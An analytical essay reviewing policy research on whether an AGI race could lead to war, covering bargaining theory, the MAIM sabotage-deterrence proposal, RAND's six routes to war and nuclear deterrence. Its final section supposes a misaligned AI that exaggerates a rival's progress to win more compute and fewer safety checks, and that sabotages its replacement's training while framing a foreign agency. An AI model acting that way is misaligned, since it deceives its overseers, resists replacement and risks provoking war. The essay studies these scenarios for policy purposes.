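Uncertainty can make leaders cautious as well as reckless. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on how AI will affect the risk of war. One contributor is James Fearon, whose theory of bargaining Goldstein applied to AIs and humans. Fearon points out that a commander who suspects the enemy has hacked his systems will be less confident in any complicated plan, which could make war slightly less likely. He also guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. But if generals believe that attackers have the advantage, as they did in 1914, they may learn otherwise only after a war has started.

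Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time will be a long period before anyone has very advanced AI, when governments can only guess at each other's progress. She argues that a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and rivals in a hurry have little reason to be open. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that spies could reduce the uncertainty. A government with a few spies inside its rival's leading AI project would know roughly what the rival can do, but their reports might also alarm it.

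Singer's argument about machine speed is the least convincing of his three. He is thinking mainly of the shorter warning from hypersonic glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle, which he says use AI-enabled control and navigation. Short warning times are much older than this technology. The Pershing II missiles that the United States sent to West Germany in 1983 steered towards their targets by radar, and could have hit the western Soviet Union about ten minutes after launch. The limits Singer recommends on such weapons would be useful whether or not the weapons contain any AI.

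The 2026 war with Iran better shows how AI changes the pace of fighting. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and one military analysis that Singer cites called the cycle of finding and hitting them a "90-second war" that went on for months. None of this led to nuclear use, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. In a war between the United States and China, forces working at that pace could destroy a command post that also served the enemy's nuclear weapons before any senior official had considered how the other side would interpret the attack.

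### Striking before the rival wins

In *Will disruptive technology cause nuclear war?*, Kroenig and Gopalaswamy (2018) argued that new technology was most likely to cause a nuclear war by upsetting the balance of power. Advanced AI could upset it on a larger scale. A state that expects its rival's AI to bring lasting dominance has the same reason to fight early as the declining side in Fearon's model.

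*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a policy on this fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI. The paper distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by tracking every submarine or shooting down every missile.

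A state that expected a rival to lose control of its AI might also bomb the rival's data centres to prevent an AI takeover, even if it fully trusted the rival's intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

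They are most worried about AI that takes over AI research. In their example, an AI does research at 100 times human speed, and its makers run 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade's work would take a year, and a rival would have very little time to decide whether to act. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider a second temptation, for the leading state to use force to secure its advantage.

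Past leaders have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and knew that the Soviet Union would eventually get them, but it didn't attack. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb Iraq's reactor in 1981, but Iraq couldn't respond with nuclear weapons. A government that expected to be permanently subjugated might take greater risks than these governments did, though people had similar fears about the atomic bomb.

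### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could also keep the peace. Governments have less reason to start a project that looks like a bid for a strategic monopoly if they know their rivals will wreck it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

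Sabotage would begin with spying on a developer's staff and messages. Next, an insider might corrupt the training data, or hackers might make the chips fail more often. If that didn't work, the attackers could openly disrupt cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that missiles would be necessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and spies could still get in.

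To stop sabotage from turning into war, they want governments to state in advance how they would respond and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. An AI could do the inspecting and report only whether a facility was following the rules, so that no human inspector learned the facility's secrets.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence overlooks a difference in punishment. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, but one caught racing for superintelligence loses a project and can begin another. If saboteurs stopped each attempt 80% of the time, to use an invented figure, a country that tried four times would still have a 59% chance of completing at least one project. A government might think those odds worth the money if success would bring lasting dominance.

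A nuclear attack is also much easier to recognise than a bid for AI dominance, which could look like a company training its next product. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, Brundage doubts that outside signs alone will reveal whether computers are doing civilian or military work. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to attack a dangerous one.

For MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues prefer attacks that resemble ordinary bugs, because these cause little diplomatic trouble, but they also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. An attack that nobody notices may delay a project, but it won't deter anyone from starting another. And once engineers know that foreign saboteurs imitate bugs, they may blame a foreign government for a training run that failed on its own.

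Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, raises two more problems in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. American AI is spread across several companies with much duplication, so it would be hard to keep it vulnerable enough to reassure China. Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's AI industry might also fail to prevent sabotage, because a state that is losing the race might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". The victim would have to threaten something the attacker valued more, so damage to a data centre could lead to war.

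Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose almost the opposite of MAIM. They want to make the American AI industry so resilient that attacking it would achieve little. This should discourage an attack on the data centres, but a rival that feared American dominance would fear it no less after learning that it couldn't stop the project. Both plans would have a better chance if the rivals came to fear the same things. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the race and finds that shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

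### Six ways to a war that probably won't happen

In July 2025, Mueller and three RAND colleagues, Zachary Burdette, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to RAND, they concluded that none of the six ways was likely to trigger a major war directly. They argue that leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, that nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and that human oversight and crisis procedures reduce the remaining risk.

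These restraints work better against some of the six than others. The first two columns of the table give the researchers' hypotheses, and the third is an assessment of how well their reasons for calm apply to each.

| Route to war | What would have to happen | How well the restraints apply |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | AI gives a state large advantages, and its leaders see a chance for aggression | Well if the target has nuclear weapons, less well if it doesn't |
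| Preventive war | Leaders fear that a rival is about to gain such advantages | Well, unless they expect to lose their own nuclear deterrent |
| Cheaper aggression | AI greatly reduces the human and material costs of fighting | Poorly for attacks on weak countries |
| Social upheaval | AI disrupts the economy, and leaders look for a foreign enemy to blame | Fairly well, because losing a war would make their position worse |
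| Accident | An AI takes military action that nobody intended | Well if there is time to explain |
| Distorted advice | An AI gives leaders false or very aggressive advice | Uncertain, because bad advice can weaken the judgement that the restraints depend on |

Mueller also sees strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. A faulty drone might kill soldiers, but leaders would still have to decide whether to fight over it. That is reassuring about a clash at sea, which governments can discuss for days, but less so about a nuclear alarm that leaves them a few minutes.

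Nuclear deterrence is the most important restraint, and Fearon defends it in detail in his paper for Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To change that, AI would have to let an attacker destroy almost all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, or intercept whatever survived. Either would require thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could also add decoys, keep its submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of an enemy navy, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance.

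Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival building superintelligent AI first doesn't justify a preventive attack. His argument about invasion is persuasive, but some of his countermeasures would themselves be dangerous, such as hiding nuclear bombs in a rival's cities. A government that found one would probably not see it as a deterrent. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash leaders and no considered view on AIs that act for themselves.

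### A peace that depends on slow change

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, starts from the same theory of war but is much more worried. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, he considers a "takeoff" in which AI automates scientific research and new weapons arrive much faster than now. He argues that even someone with no idea whether this would help or harm should be concerned. If a takeoff were equally likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war to a tenth or to multiply it by ten, the average risk would be about five times today's. His numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a large change in a small risk raises the risk on average when the change could go either way.

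He thinks peace could fail in two ways. In what he calls "fundamental instability", no peaceful arrangement remains that everyone has an interest in keeping. In a "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it. They might misunderstand their position and hold out for a better deal, or not have time to build trust in an untried arrangement.

One cause of instability in Fearon's model is that states might break their promises, and this problem would be worse if one state got far enough ahead to be safe from retaliation. Cotton-Barratt adds that AI could change what leaders want. A dictator who could rule without human supporters would have less to fear from an unpopular war, and even elected leaders might stop expecting voters to decide their future.

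He recommends early agreements to share the power AI brings as well as the wealth, because many people and institutions want power for its own sake. AI might eventually help negotiate and enforce such agreements, but he expects the danger to come before anyone trusts it to do so. He is wary of a temporary pause in AI development because progress might continue in secret, or be even more sudden afterwards. He sets aside wars that a misaligned AI starts deliberately.

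### Where they disagree

Cotton-Barratt bases his analysis on Fearon's 1995 paper, so the two sides largely agree about why states fight, but they disagree about whether, and how quickly, AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that he doesn't expect AI capable of improving itself before the 2030s, and assumes that armies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. That would give countries time to add submarines and decoys. If new weapons arrived within months, the restraints that RAND's researchers rely on would be untested in those conditions.

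False beliefs could cause a war even if Fearon is right about the technology. Mueller accepts this, and advises that while the United States is ahead and its rival is nervous, it should not exaggerate what its AI could do in a war. He also recognises that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate, because doing so attracts investors.

Events in 2026 support both sides. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired, leaving the two countries without a binding cap for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). As China's arsenal grows, a disarming attack on the country becomes less plausible, as Fearon would expect, but a force that can launch on warning is also more exposed to false alarms. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, but only at the last moment. The United States and China agreed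 to set up their channel for AI incidents while their race continued.

The war with Iran, which Singer says may have been partly about nuclear weapons, shows that governments will still use force against a country that can't retaliate with them. It is much weaker evidence of how they would treat a country that can. There is no public evidence that any government has yet believed a nuclear-armed rival was months away from lasting dominance, so the preventive-war argument hasn't really been tested.

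### An opening for a manipulative AI

A misaligned AI could more easily manipulate governments that already fear each other's AI. Officials who wanted to know how close a rival was to superintelligence would probably ask their own AI systems to assess the evidence. Most of that evidence would concern software and test results inside foreign laboratories, which officials could not check with an instrument like radar. An AI that exaggerated the rival's progress could get more computers and fewer safety checks, much as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*.

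MAIM could give such an AI another opportunity. If its developer was training a replacement, the AI might ruin the training run and leave traces that pointed to a foreign intelligence agency. Officials who expected sabotage would easily believe that the agency was responsible. The AI would have delayed its replacement, and the two governments would be less likely to share information about what had happened.

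Such an AI would usually gain more from a long race between two suspicious governments than from a war. But to keep the race going, it would have to keep both governments frightened, and it could misjudge how much fear would make one of them attack.
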